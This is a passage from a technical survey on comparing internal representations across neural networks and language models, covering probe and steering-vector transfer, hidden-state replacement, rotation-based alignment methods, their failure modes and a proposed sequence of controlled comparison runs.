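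They scored each transferred probe by dividing its performance above chance by that of the target's own probe. For example, if chance is 50 percent, the target's probe ranks 96 percent of pairs correctly, and the transferred probe ranks 89 percent correctly, the score is 39/46, or 85 percent. They scored steering by the transferred vector's effect relative to that of the target's own mean difference, with both vectors compared at the same level of side effect.

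| Concept | Transferred probe, share kept | Transferred mean difference, share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| Whether the model can answer the question | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept in the first row. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because performance near the ceiling changes little even when the classes become noticeably less separate. On a scale that measures separation directly, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The same three models appear throughout, so the 12 cases are not independent. Sadeghi and Becker classed nine as inconclusive by criteria they had fixed in advance.

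The maps fitted rather poorly on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, with an $R^2$ of 0.13 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out neutral text. This may explain part of the lost steering effect, and maps fitted to more relevant text might do better. Still, a map that missed most of the variation in the hidden states could carry a single concept reasonably well.

Agarwal (2026) compared steering on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that translated vectors had an effect in 71.0 percent of cases, compared with 68.0 percent for the target's native vectors and 65.7 percent for a baseline. The advantage of the translated vectors was not significant (p = 0.14). These figures use the best strength for each pair, which could make a weak direction look better than it is. Because the baseline was so close, the figures give little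 indication of how much of the effect came from the translation.

None of these comparisons shows whether the map needs to stretch anything. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by comparing a Procrustes map with a ridge map, which they call the best linear map. They worked with a vector for each word in the vocabulary, namely the direction in the hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. To find it, they averaged the derivatives of the model's final state with respect to the chosen layer over many contexts, and then traced the word's unembedding vector back through the average:

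$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

Here $J$ is the average matrix of derivatives and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of word $t$. Both maps were fitted to the vectors of 6,000 words and tested on 300 others, using 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

For each test word, they steered the target with the mapped vector and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They then compared these changes with those produced by the target's own vector. Steering towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so the test covers side effects as well as the intended word. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that both vectors put the words' changes in the same order.

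| Layer | Rotation | Best linear map | Rotation as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (53% of depth) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 92% |
| Late (87% of depth) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 92% |

Shuffling the word pairs before fitting reduced the correlations to zero or below. Maps fitted to ordinary hidden states gave results similar to those from the unshuffled pairs, with 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge. The difference between rotation and ridge seems to come mostly from stretching, because a map that rescales each space using its own covariance and otherwise only rotates reached 0.84 and 0.77, nearly as high as ridge. For steering, restricting the map to a rotation therefore gives only slightly worse results.

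The 92 percent is a ratio of correlations, so it doesn't measure how strongly the mapped vector steers. In other experiments in the same work, both a rotation and the best linear map had weak effects between language models and image classifiers that had never received text. The rotation had about 84 percent of the linear map's effect but only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiver's own vector, so a high ratio between two maps doesn't show that either one is strong.

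Steering strength can also change which map looks better. Murphy and Brostow moved word vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, to try to make it report a different object in a photograph. At a strength of 0.05, the linear map succeeded 85 percent of the time and the rotation 72 percent. At 0.08, the rotation reached 87 percent, while the linear map got worse. The two were about equal when each was used at its own calibrated strength.

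### Replacing the target's hidden state

Steering leaves most of the target's state unchanged. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested whether one model could pass on an intermediate stage of its reasoning by transferring its hidden states. The source was Pythia 160M and the target was Pythia 410M, which have the same tokeniser and training data. A linear map, trained on target states rescaled to length one, achieved an $R^2$ of 0.88 and an average cosine of 0.97.

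The test was 396 questions that require combining facts from a passage. Both models read the passage and question, and Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated states two thirds of the way through the target model. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| What the target received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| Text written by the source, instead of the passage | 8.3% |
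| A small translated vector, added to its own state | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the translated state | 4.9% |
| The translated state as a replacement | 0.3% |
| The same replacement, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| A translated state from another question | 0.5% |
| Its own state, put back by the same procedure | 8.8% |

The last row rules out an error in the insertion procedure. The translated states had a length of about 0.85, compared with about 69 for the target model's own states, but correcting this barely helped. The replacement from the right question did hardly better than one from another question, so there is little sign that the target model could use anything specific to the question. Zhang and Xin attribute the failure to a remaining error in the direction or distribution of the translated states.

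The result for the added vector is much less informative than the damage from replacement. The target already had the whole passage as input, and the source was a smaller model given the same passage. Even adding the source's written text did no better than adding nothing. With so little to gain, an increase of 0.4 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.4 to 1.3) can't show whether the map transferred anything useful.

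In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:", without the question, so it had more to gain from a translated state. Halfway through the target's layers, he replaced the state at the last position with one translated from another model that had read the question. The map was a small nonlinear network, so a failure here can't be explained by a linear map being too simple.

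The map did well when no model had to use its output. Among 20 held-out questions, the target state nearest to a translated state belonged to the right question 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. In the causal test, the target model generated 25 tokens from the translated state, and the study checked whether the text was closer to the source's question than to the other 19. The control used a translated state from a different question.

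| Source and target | Right question's state | Wrong question's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B into Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B into Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini into Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair shows an effect, with 7 successes in 30 trials. Its corrected p-value of 0.047 is probably too low, because the trials repeat ten questions three times each and the test treats them as independent. The failures with Mistral might come from its size, the choice of layer or the use of a compressed version, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

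In the successful cases, the target model typically received some information about the topic but not the specific question, so it produced related text instead of the answer. A question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

### Why adding works more often than replacing

A replacement requires the map to get the whole hidden state right. If $\varepsilon$ is the map's error on one state, the target receives

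$$h^{new} = Mh_S + c = h_T + \varepsilon$$

With steering, the target receives its own state plus a vector whose length the experimenter chooses:

$$h^{new} = h_T + a\,\|h_T\|\,\frac{Mv}{\|Mv\|}$$

Zhang and Xin's experiment reached a cosine of 0.97, but even at the right length, a vector with that cosine misses its target by about 23 percent of the vector's length, and this error occurred at every position in the prompt at once. Sadeghi and Becker's reference strength in LLaMA and Qwen was $a = 0.1$, so the steering vector was only 10 percent as long as the hidden state. If the map turns such a vector by 60 degrees, the vector keeps half its length in the intended direction, and the rest of the state is unchanged. This explains how maps with an $R^2$ below 0.5 could steer a model, while a map with an $R^2$ of 0.88 couldn't replace hidden states.

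Replacement doesn't always fail, however. Chen and colleagues' combined models replaced every hidden state at one layer and could still predict ordinary text, especially in GPT-2. Their maps reproduced the target's states at their original scale. Their loss was also averaged over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict from grammar and topic, whereas a multi-hop question has one right answer and requires the target to keep track of particular facts. The differences in scale and task could both matter, but no experiment here varies them separately.

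A steering test is also easier to pass because many outputs count as success. To shift sentiment, the map only has to make positive words more likely in general, and a change of language counts whatever the answer says. Steering is therefore weak evidence that two models share a causal variable in the sense that the counting experiments require. Chen and colleagues set the state's component along the transferred direction to a typical value computed in the target model, so the source supplied only the direction. In an interchange intervention, the source would also supply the value, and the target would have to produce the matching behaviour for each value.

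In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) ran a test of this stricter kind on language-model components. Each system consisted of four cells built on the same frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B model, which passed a number from 0 to 16 along a chain and applied an operation to it at each step. The cells communicated only through learned vectors, called packets. Within one system, swapping packets that carried the same number preserved the behaviour at least 94 percent of the time. Inserting a packet that carried a different number changed the output to the predicted answer, so the number was a causal variable of each system.

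Marincat then tried to exchange packets between systems, fitting maps on nine of the numbers and testing them on the other eight. The table gives the average success rate for the 26 ordered pairs of systems with different initial weights. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

| Map between systems | Success on the eight new numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| Rotation | 35.6% |
| Affine | 19.9% |
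| Small nonlinear network | 10.3% |

No pair reached the 90 percent threshold that Marincat had set in advance. On the nine numbers used for fitting, rotations worked 99.8 percent of the time even at new positions in the chain, so a test without new numbers would have made the systems look almost fully compatible. The more flexible maps did worse on the new numbers, probably because nine clusters are too few to determine an affine map between spaces with hundreds of dimensions. One pair of systems that had started from the same initial weights needed no map, and their packets were interchangeable in every test.

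## When the rotation method gives the wrong answer

If a linear map transfers a variable and a rotation doesn't, the two networks may not share the variable, or the rotation method may have missed it. The rotation method can also give a false positive, with a high IIA for directions that the network doesn't normally use.

### Unequal scales and slanted directions

Grant gives each network one orthogonal matrix and one scale, so a swap between networks stretches every direction by the same factor. Suppose, as an invented example, that two networks both store variables $p$ and $q$ on perpendicular axes. The source stores both at one unit of activation per unit of value. The target stores $p$ at twice that scale and $q$ at the same scale. If both variables equal 4, the source state is (4, 4) and the target needs (8, 4). With a common scale of 1.5, it receives

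$$1.5\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

and reads $p$ as 3 and $q$ as 6. No other common scale works, since $p$ needs a factor of 2 and $q$ a factor of 1. An unrestricted matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal transfers both exactly. The rotation method fails here although the networks share both variables.

This can only happen when one fit has to cover both variables, or one variable that occupies several unevenly stretched directions. Fitting $p$ and $q$ separately solves the problem by giving each its own scale. Unequal scales can't explain why DAS finds no swappable Count within a Same-Object GRU, because the scale cancels when source and target are the same network. They also can't explain the advantage of Grant's linear baselines, because those baselines are scaled orthogonal matrices. They are a more serious concern when a study's baseline is an unrestricted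 matrix.

The rotation method can make errors even within one network when variables lie along directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose Count lies along one direction of the hidden state and a second variable lies along another, at 60 degrees to the first. A one-dimensional swap reads and writes along the same line. If that line is perpendicular to the second variable's direction, the swap reads Count correctly, but raising Count by 4 lowers the second variable by 2. If the line is Count's own direction, the second variable doesn't change, but half of any difference in it between the two runs is added to Count.

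An invertible matrix that isn't a rotation can read along one direction and write along another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, used one in their experiments on synthetic data:

$$X=(MM^\top+\lambda I)\,S$$

Training adjusts $M$ and the diagonal matrix $S$, which gives each column a sign. The constant $\lambda=0.1$ and a similar margin in $S$ keep $X$ invertible.

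This extra freedom can change the result. In the hypothetical counter, Count is $2z-x$, where $z$ is the number of demonstrations and $x$ is idle. Starting from $z=4$ and $x=5$, the rotation's swap raised $z$ only to 4.8 instead of 6. An invertible matrix can read $2z-x$ and write along (1, 1), which changes the state to $z=6$ and $x=7$, so the network produces the right number of responses. The network would also reach this state normally after six demonstrations and one response. Whether this is a false positive depends partly on the definition. The swap does what a change in Count should do, but the network never computes Count, and one of the two variables in the readout, $x$, has no effect. Either way, a low IIA with a rotation doesn't rule out a more general linear alignment.

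### Curves, subspace size and failed training

Some variables may not lie along straight lines. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation can still handle a circle if the swap covers both of the circle's dimensions and no other variable uses them. But if the swap covers only one dimension ($k=1$), it combines one coordinate of Monday with the other coordinate of Thursday, and the result may not represent any day.

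The problem is harder when two variables share the plane. Let the angle around the circle encode one variable and the distance from the centre another. The source is at (0, 1), with angle 90 degrees and distance 1, and the target is at (2, 0), with angle zero and distance 2. Transferring only the angle should produce (0, 2). Swapping the second coordinate produces (2, 1), at an angle of about 27 degrees, and swapping both produces (0, 1), which also transfers the source's distance. No value of $k$ gives the right answer for all pairs, but an alignment that converted the plane to polar coordinates would.

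Trying several values of $k$ can help find a variable that needs more dimensions, but not one whose representation is entangled with another variable's. Failed training would also produce a low IIA at every $k$.

Failed training can be hard to recognise. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear alignment to an untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have recorded a failure. The two smallest models converged only with double-precision arithmetic and a higher learning rate. Sutter and colleagues also tested five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, and they could not fit an alignment to one copy that had learned the task. They suspect poor optimisation, because they hadn't tuned the training extensively. These were mostly nonlinear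 alignments, so rotations may train more smoothly.

### A swap that works through a silent direction

Even an ordinary rotation can produce false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can change behaviour through a parallel path instead of the one the network normally uses. According to Grant and colleagues' summary of the work, the effect comes from combining the null space with dormant directions. A dormant direction has the same value on every input, but changing that value would change the output.

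A small invented network shows how this works. It has three coordinates:

- $c$ holds Count, and the network uses it.
- $u$ is an idle copy of Count, with no effect on anything.
- $d$ is zero on every input.

The network produces $c+2d$ responses, which is normally just $c$ because $d$ is always zero. We can try several swaps between a target with a Count of 3 and a source with a Count of 7.

| State | $c$ | $u$ | $d$ | Responses, $c+2d$ |
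|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target before the swap | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Source | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Target after swapping $c$ | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Target after swapping $u$ | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Target after swapping $d$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Target after swapping the diagonal of $u$ and $d$ | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Swapping $u$ or $d$ alone does nothing, but swapping along the diagonal between them gives the right answer without touching $c$. This happens in four steps:

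1. The source and target differ by 4 along $u$ and by nothing along $d$.
2. Measured along the diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the difference is $4/\sqrt2$.
3. Writing that difference back along the diagonal adds 2 to $u$ and 2 to $d$.
4. The change in $u$ has no effect, but the change in $d$ adds 4 responses.

The arithmetic works for every pair of counts, so IIA is perfect on held-out data too. The behavioural loss is zero for both the diagonal and $c$, so minimising it does not favour the direction the network uses.

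Swaps within one network are supposed to catch directions that only read idle activity, and they do catch $u$. They miss the diagonal because it reads through $u$ but writes through $d$. The network in this example has a Count, so the experimenter is wrong only about its location. But the same combination could make Count look swappable in a network whose normal mechanism doesn't use Count, if it had an idle copy of Count and a silent direction that shifted the network's stopping point.

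Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, it argues that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than basic flaws in the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) also argue that the illusions depend on this definition. In the invented network, $d$ has causal effects, since setting it to 2 changes the output. Someone who only wants to control the network can therefore use the diagonal, but it doesn't show how the network counts, because $d$ plays no part in counting on any real input. The comparison between two counting networks is about how they count, so the diagonal is a wrong answer for that purpose.

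### Swaps that leave the natural range

No natural input gives $d$ a value of 2, so comparing swapped states with natural ones would detect the diagonal. But many harmless swaps also produce states that the network would never reach without intervention, so the comparison would flag those too.

Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes of the natural set, some coordinate swaps produce points outside it. Repeated swaps stay within the set only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes do. In a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, for example, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. A rotation method swaps coordinates along the rotated axes, so the box would have to be aligned with those.

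They also measured the effect in language models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters, using DAS with learned boundaries, mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoders. Their main measure was earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a matched natural sample was.

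Grant and colleagues say that whether the departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. It is harmless for many purposes if it lies in the behavioural null space. They give the example of a variable that affects behaviour only through its sign. Suppose Phase works like this, and its coordinate is 0.5 when Count is 1 and 2.0 when Count is 20. Swapping a Count of 20 into the first state produces a pair of values that never occur together, but Phase is still positive, so the network behaves correctly. The swap is still good evidence about Count, but it would be poor evidence about how the next layer handles Phase, because changes that don't affect the network's output can still alter the layers before it.

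The main harmful example is a small classifier that receives four numbers and has three internal units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. It predicts class A if the sum of the units is above zero. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average B input from the average A input gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B input switches the prediction to A, as intended, but only the third unit is active, and it outputs zero on all four natural inputs. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a theory about how the network recognises A, even though the network doesn't use that unit to recognise natural A inputs.

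Such a path can also cause errors later. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context value that can push the network towards predicting C. After the intervention, the network predicts A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, it wouldn't predict C at any value below 1. A test that used only context values below 0.75 wouldn't reveal the problem. A counting network could have the same problem if a swap worked at the quantities in the test set but failed at others.

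Grant and colleagues also give an example of an interchange intervention that goes wrong without a silent unit. The output has weights (1, −1, ½, ½), and the first two coordinates are always equal before the intervention, so their contributions cancel. The target state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with an output of 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), with an output of −1. Replacing only the target's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, the same as the source's. The output changes because the first two coordinates no longer cancel, even though the last two, which normally determine it, are unchanged. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, except perhaps when the inputs vary along only a few directions.

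### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

They tested Grant's extra loss as a remedy, which trains swapped states to resemble natural states with the right variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

They then applied the loss only to the directions that encode the variables, and trained on it alone, without a behavioural loss. The data were synthetic vectors in ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions.

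| Training signal | Divergence | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Similarity to natural states | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

IIA is so close to 1 in both rows that it couldn't have revealed the difference in divergence. In a harder test, alignments were fitted on one group of classes and tested on another, and the similarity loss did better. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variance in IIA on new classes. This suggests that alignments which stay close to natural states generalise better, but the runs used different losses, so divergence itself may not have caused the errors.

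Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that less divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden paths stay inactive. They also lack a general way to tell which divergence is harmful. They obtain the loss's targets by averaging natural states, which has its own risk. In their small classifier, the average of the two natural A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for this average, so the network doesn't classify it as an A.

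One proposed practical check is to find the natural states nearest to a swapped state, estimate the flat surface they lie on, and isolate the part of the swapped state that lies off that surface. That part is then added to many natural states. If the output never changes, the departure from the surface is probably harmless, though the check can miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

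The loss and the check can both be used with linear maps other than rotations. A linear map trained on behaviour also puts the target network into unusual states, so divergence is a problem for both methods and can't by itself explain a gap between them.

### How flexible an alignment may be

Curved variables are a reason to replace the rotation with a nonlinear alignment. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some restriction this makes the test meaningless, because a perfect alignment then exists between any suitable network and any program for its task. They make five assumptions:

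- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the program's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the alignment works much like a lookup table. Every input leaves a different hidden state, so the state identifies the input. The alignment can therefore store that identity in each new coordinate, including the one it labels Count. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the target input. The program determines the correct output for this pair, and the alignment's inverse sends the pair to some hidden state that produces that output. There are always enough hidden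 states for this, because the pairs are countable and the states form a continuum.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem guarantees that the alignment exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from data. The proof also relies on divergence, because it maps each new combination of coordinates to a hidden state that the network doesn't reach on any input. The construction would fail if swapped states had to be natural.

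Their experiments show that flexible alignments can come close to this in practice. They used reversible networks as the alignments because these are nonlinear but exactly invertible. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in the first. The nonlinear alignment had a nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. It even exceeded an IIA of 0.80 on networks with random weights.

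They repeated this experiment with Pythia language models of four sizes. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict that she gives it to Juana. The proposed variable records which of the two names appears again. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a nonlinear alignment reached 100 percent IIA on untrained models of all four sizes. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters still failed the task when fully trained, and scored lower than their untrained versions. None of these failing models satisfies the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments cover cases that the proof does not.

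The training and test sentences were different but could share names, and the perfect score on untrained models depended on this overlap. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the nonlinear alignment failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it was still perfect, and a rotation did reasonably well. At least in this case, testing on new names distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

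But even a network that has learned the task can fit the wrong program. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a logical formula that two different programs can compute, and forced each network to use one of the programs. The table gives approximate IIA in the layer where they built in the program's variables.

| Program built into the network | Program tested | Rotation | Nonlinear alignment |
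|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1.00 | nearly 1.00 |
| First | Second | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| Second | Second | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | First | 0.65 | 1.00 |

This experiment is probably the best evidence for restricting the alignment, because the experimenters knew the right answer. The rotation identified the built-in program both times, while the nonlinear alignment couldn't distinguish the two programs. However, the built-in variables occupied ordinary neurons, which suits a rotation, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rotation would do if the network had stored them on curves.

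Flexible alignments can also fail. One proposed program for the object-comparison task copies the first object into a variable, and its IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of alignment. The nonlinear alignment fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55 percent even on the training data. The hidden states were all different, so they contained the necessary information, but the alignment was too small to learn the complicated function that exists according to the theorem. A failed nonlinear alignment is therefore also weak evidence that a network doesn't implement a program.

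Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. They advise choosing the type of alignment case by case, and using a linear one if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Grant and colleagues, writing later in 2025, take the result as a reason to doubt what nonlinear interventions reveal, and restrict their own analysis to linear ones.

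A free one-way linear map is enough to test whether the source contains the necessary information in linear form. To test for a shared variable, it makes sense to start with a rotation and relax it to an invertible matrix if unequal scales or non-orthogonal directions seem likely. A nonlinear alignment needs much more supporting evidence, because it can distort the space until every swap works. An IIA of 0.95 from such an alignment for Count in the Same-Object GRUs would mean little unless the result also held for quantities left out of the fit and the same procedure failed on an untrained GRU.

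## Running a fair comparison and reading it

Suppose a linear map transfers Count between two networks with an IIA of 0.95, while MAS reaches 0.40. A typical baseline differs from MAS in its matrix family, its training signal, the directions it trains and the portion of the hidden state it replaces, so the gap could come from any of these. To find the cause, the experimenter can start from the one-way map and change one of these choices at a time.

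### What every run should share

Every run needs the same two networks, layers, training and test interventions, and scoring rule. A whole-state map transfers Phase as well as Count, so it and a Count swap have different correct answers when the source and target are in different phases. The main comparison should therefore use only pairs in the same phase, where both procedures should lead to the same continuation. Pairs in different phases are useful for testing the Count swap separately, because only they show whether Count moves without Phase.

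The offset is a fifth difference, and it is easy to overlook. Practical linear baselines usually include one, while Grant's matrices have only a scale. Centring both networks' states on their training averages before every run removes most of the advantage that the offset gives the linear baseline.

The two variables should also cover the same range of values. When Grant aligned Count with the running total in arithmetic networks, IIA was much higher if he restricted the totals to between 1 and 10. It was still lower than when he aligned Count with the number of remaining operations, so the range explained only part of the difference.

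For each run, it makes sense to record both the source-to-target IIA and the lowest IIA across all directions the run allows. Comparing the lowest MAS score with the map's single score would exaggerate the gap.

### The sequence of runs

| Run | Matrix | Training signal | Directions trained | Part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrestricted | Target's hidden states | Source to target | Whole state |
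| 2 | Unrestricted | Behaviour | Source to target | Whole state |
| 3 | Scaled orthogonal | Behaviour | Source to target | Whole state |
| 4 | Scaled orthogonal | Behaviour | Source to target | $k$ coordinates |
| 5 | Scaled orthogonal | Behaviour | Both ways between the networks | $k$ coordinates |
| 6 (MAS) | Scaled orthogonal | Behaviour | Both ways, and within each network | $k$ coordinates |

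Run 2 should start from run 1's solution, because behavioural training from a random matrix sometimes gets stuck. If the score rises, the activation fit had errors along directions that affect the output.

A drop at run 3 would mean that the map needs to stretch some directions more than others. Sadeghi and Becker tested this change on its own when they transferred probes between language models. A Procrustes map did about as well as a ridge map in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma. With the Procrustes map, they kept 57 and 76 percent of the performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86 and 91 percent with the ridge map. Sadeghi and Becker did not repeat the comparison for steering.

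Run 4 needs a rotation for each network to determine which coordinates to swap. When $k$ equals the full width, run 4 is identical to run 3, so the experimenter can start there and lower $k$ gradually, for example from 128 to 64, 16 and 4. A drop shows that the transfer needs more dimensions, or that the activity left in the target conflicts with the new value.

Another test, which needs no further training, is to use the source's rotation from run 4 for swaps within the source network. If the one-way score is high but these swaps fail, the rotation can read Count from the source but can't write it there.

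An earlier version of Grant's comparison nearly isolated the effect of how many directions are trained and scored, because its linear map was equivalent to MAS trained and scored in one direction. So neither the matrix family nor the training signal can explain why only the linear map transferred Count between Same-Object GRUs.

The size of a drop may depend on the order in which the experimenter makes the changes. If one change has a large effect, the experimenter should repeat it from another starting point before attributing the whole gap to it.

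### Counting the parameters

One might suspect that the map does better simply because it has more parameters. For networks of width $d$, a matrix of rank $r$ has $r(2d-r)$ degrees of freedom, while a swap of $k$ coordinates has

$$2k(d-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 1$$

The terms count the choice of a $k$-dimensional subspace in each network, the rotation that matches one subspace to the other, and the ratio of the scales. At width 128, the figures are:

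| Method | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted one-way map | 16,384 |
| Two full rotations | 16,256 |
| Swap of 64 coordinates | 10,209 |
| Swap of 4 coordinates | 999 |
| One-way map of rank 2 | 508 |

The two full rotations have almost as many parameters as the unrestricted map, but many of these parameters do not affect the swap. For example, rotating the unswapped coordinates among themselves does not change the result.

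Parameter count alone doesn't explain the gap. Between Multi-Object GRUs, a rank-2 map was nearly perfect with about 3 percent of the unrestricted map's parameters. Grant's maps share one scale and keep their directions perpendicular, so his rank-2 map has exactly 506 parameters. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak also found that widening the convolution between two image classifiers from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 hardly changed the error, even though it gave the convolution 81 times as many weights.

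A more likely explanation is that the parameters have to satisfy different numbers of conditions. The same two rotations in MAS have to work in four directions, while a one-way map has to work in only one.

### Controls

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| DAS within each network | A failure inside one network looks like a mismatch between the two |
| Shuffled pairs | The score doesn't depend on which states correspond |
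| Untrained source network | The architecture supplies the information without any learning |
| Random rotation with the same $k$ | Swapping any $k$ coordinates would work |
| Matched rank | One method does better because it transfers more dimensions |
| Held-out combinations of values | The fit has only memorised matching points |
| Several seeds | The result depends on one pair of networks or one training run |

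Two of the four directions in MAS are swaps within one network, and DAS trains a rotation specifically for such swaps. The lowest MAS score therefore can't exceed the lower of the two DAS scores, unless DAS failed to find the best rotation. This ceiling is about 0.37 for the Same-Object GRUs, and it doesn't apply to a one-way map.

The ceiling can be very low. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained DAS with learned boundaries to swap the carry in addition problems, separately in two versions of a language model. The swaps produced the counterfactual answer for 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6 percent) in one version and 8 of 64 (12.5 percent) in the other. A failed attempt to swap the carry between the two versions would therefore not show whether they match.

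The experimenter shuffles the pairs by matching each source state with the wrong target state, or with the wrong desired output if training uses behaviour, and then fits the map again. In a counting experiment, the states in each shuffled pair must have different Counts, because two states with the same Count are still a correct pair.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) shows how to build such controls, although it works within single language models instead of between networks. It rotates the hidden states for non-English claims onto those for the same claims in English. Each of its eleven controls breaks one assumption and keeps the data and fitting procedure the same. One pairs the claims at random, and another replaces the rotation with a ridge map. On average over eight models, both did worse than the properly paired rotation, so the ridge map's extra freedom gave no advantage here. The ridge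 penalty was one hundredth of the average eigenvalue of $A^\top A$, which adjusts it to the scale of the activations.

Shuffled pairs can score above zero. *SharedSAE* compared the directions that four language models use for the same features. By one measure of similarity, the models scored 0.34 with the right pairs and 0.17 with shuffled ones, and by another they scored 0.31 and 0.00. The shuffled score can also vary between pairs of models. When Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the concept labels before computing a mean difference, the 95th percentile of its cosine with the target model's own mean difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore exceed the 95th percentile for one pair of models but not for another.

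Untrained source networks can do surprisingly well. Bansal and colleagues joined an untrained ResNet-18 to a trained one and found a low stitching penalty at early layers, where the two networks were also similar by CKA. An untrained GRU may retain some information about how many tokens it has processed, so comparing its score with the trained source's score shows how much of the map's success comes from what the source learned.

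A random rotation matters most when $k$ is large. Suppose Count lies along a single direction in a 128-dimensional GRU. Swapping 64 random directions would move Count about halfway to the source's value on average, so a source Count of 7 and a target Count of 3 would give roughly 5. The swap fails for most pairs but can succeed when the two counts are close.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used random neurons for a similar purpose. They selected neurons associated with sycophancy in 23 language models and aligned pairs of models using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The average correlation between activations was 0.515 for the selected neurons and 0.222 for random ones. For a measure of how much the neurons contributed to their layer's output, the figures were 0.648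 and 0.233. The method therefore produced correlations of about 0.2 even when the neurons were not chosen for relevance.

Random controls are useful for behaviour too. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions where the models were uncertain and wrong, the mean difference raised the rate of this answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. In Zhang and Xin's experiment, by contrast, translated states were no more useful to the target than noise. Replacing the target's hidden states with zeros lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by 8.8, about as much as replacing them with translated states.

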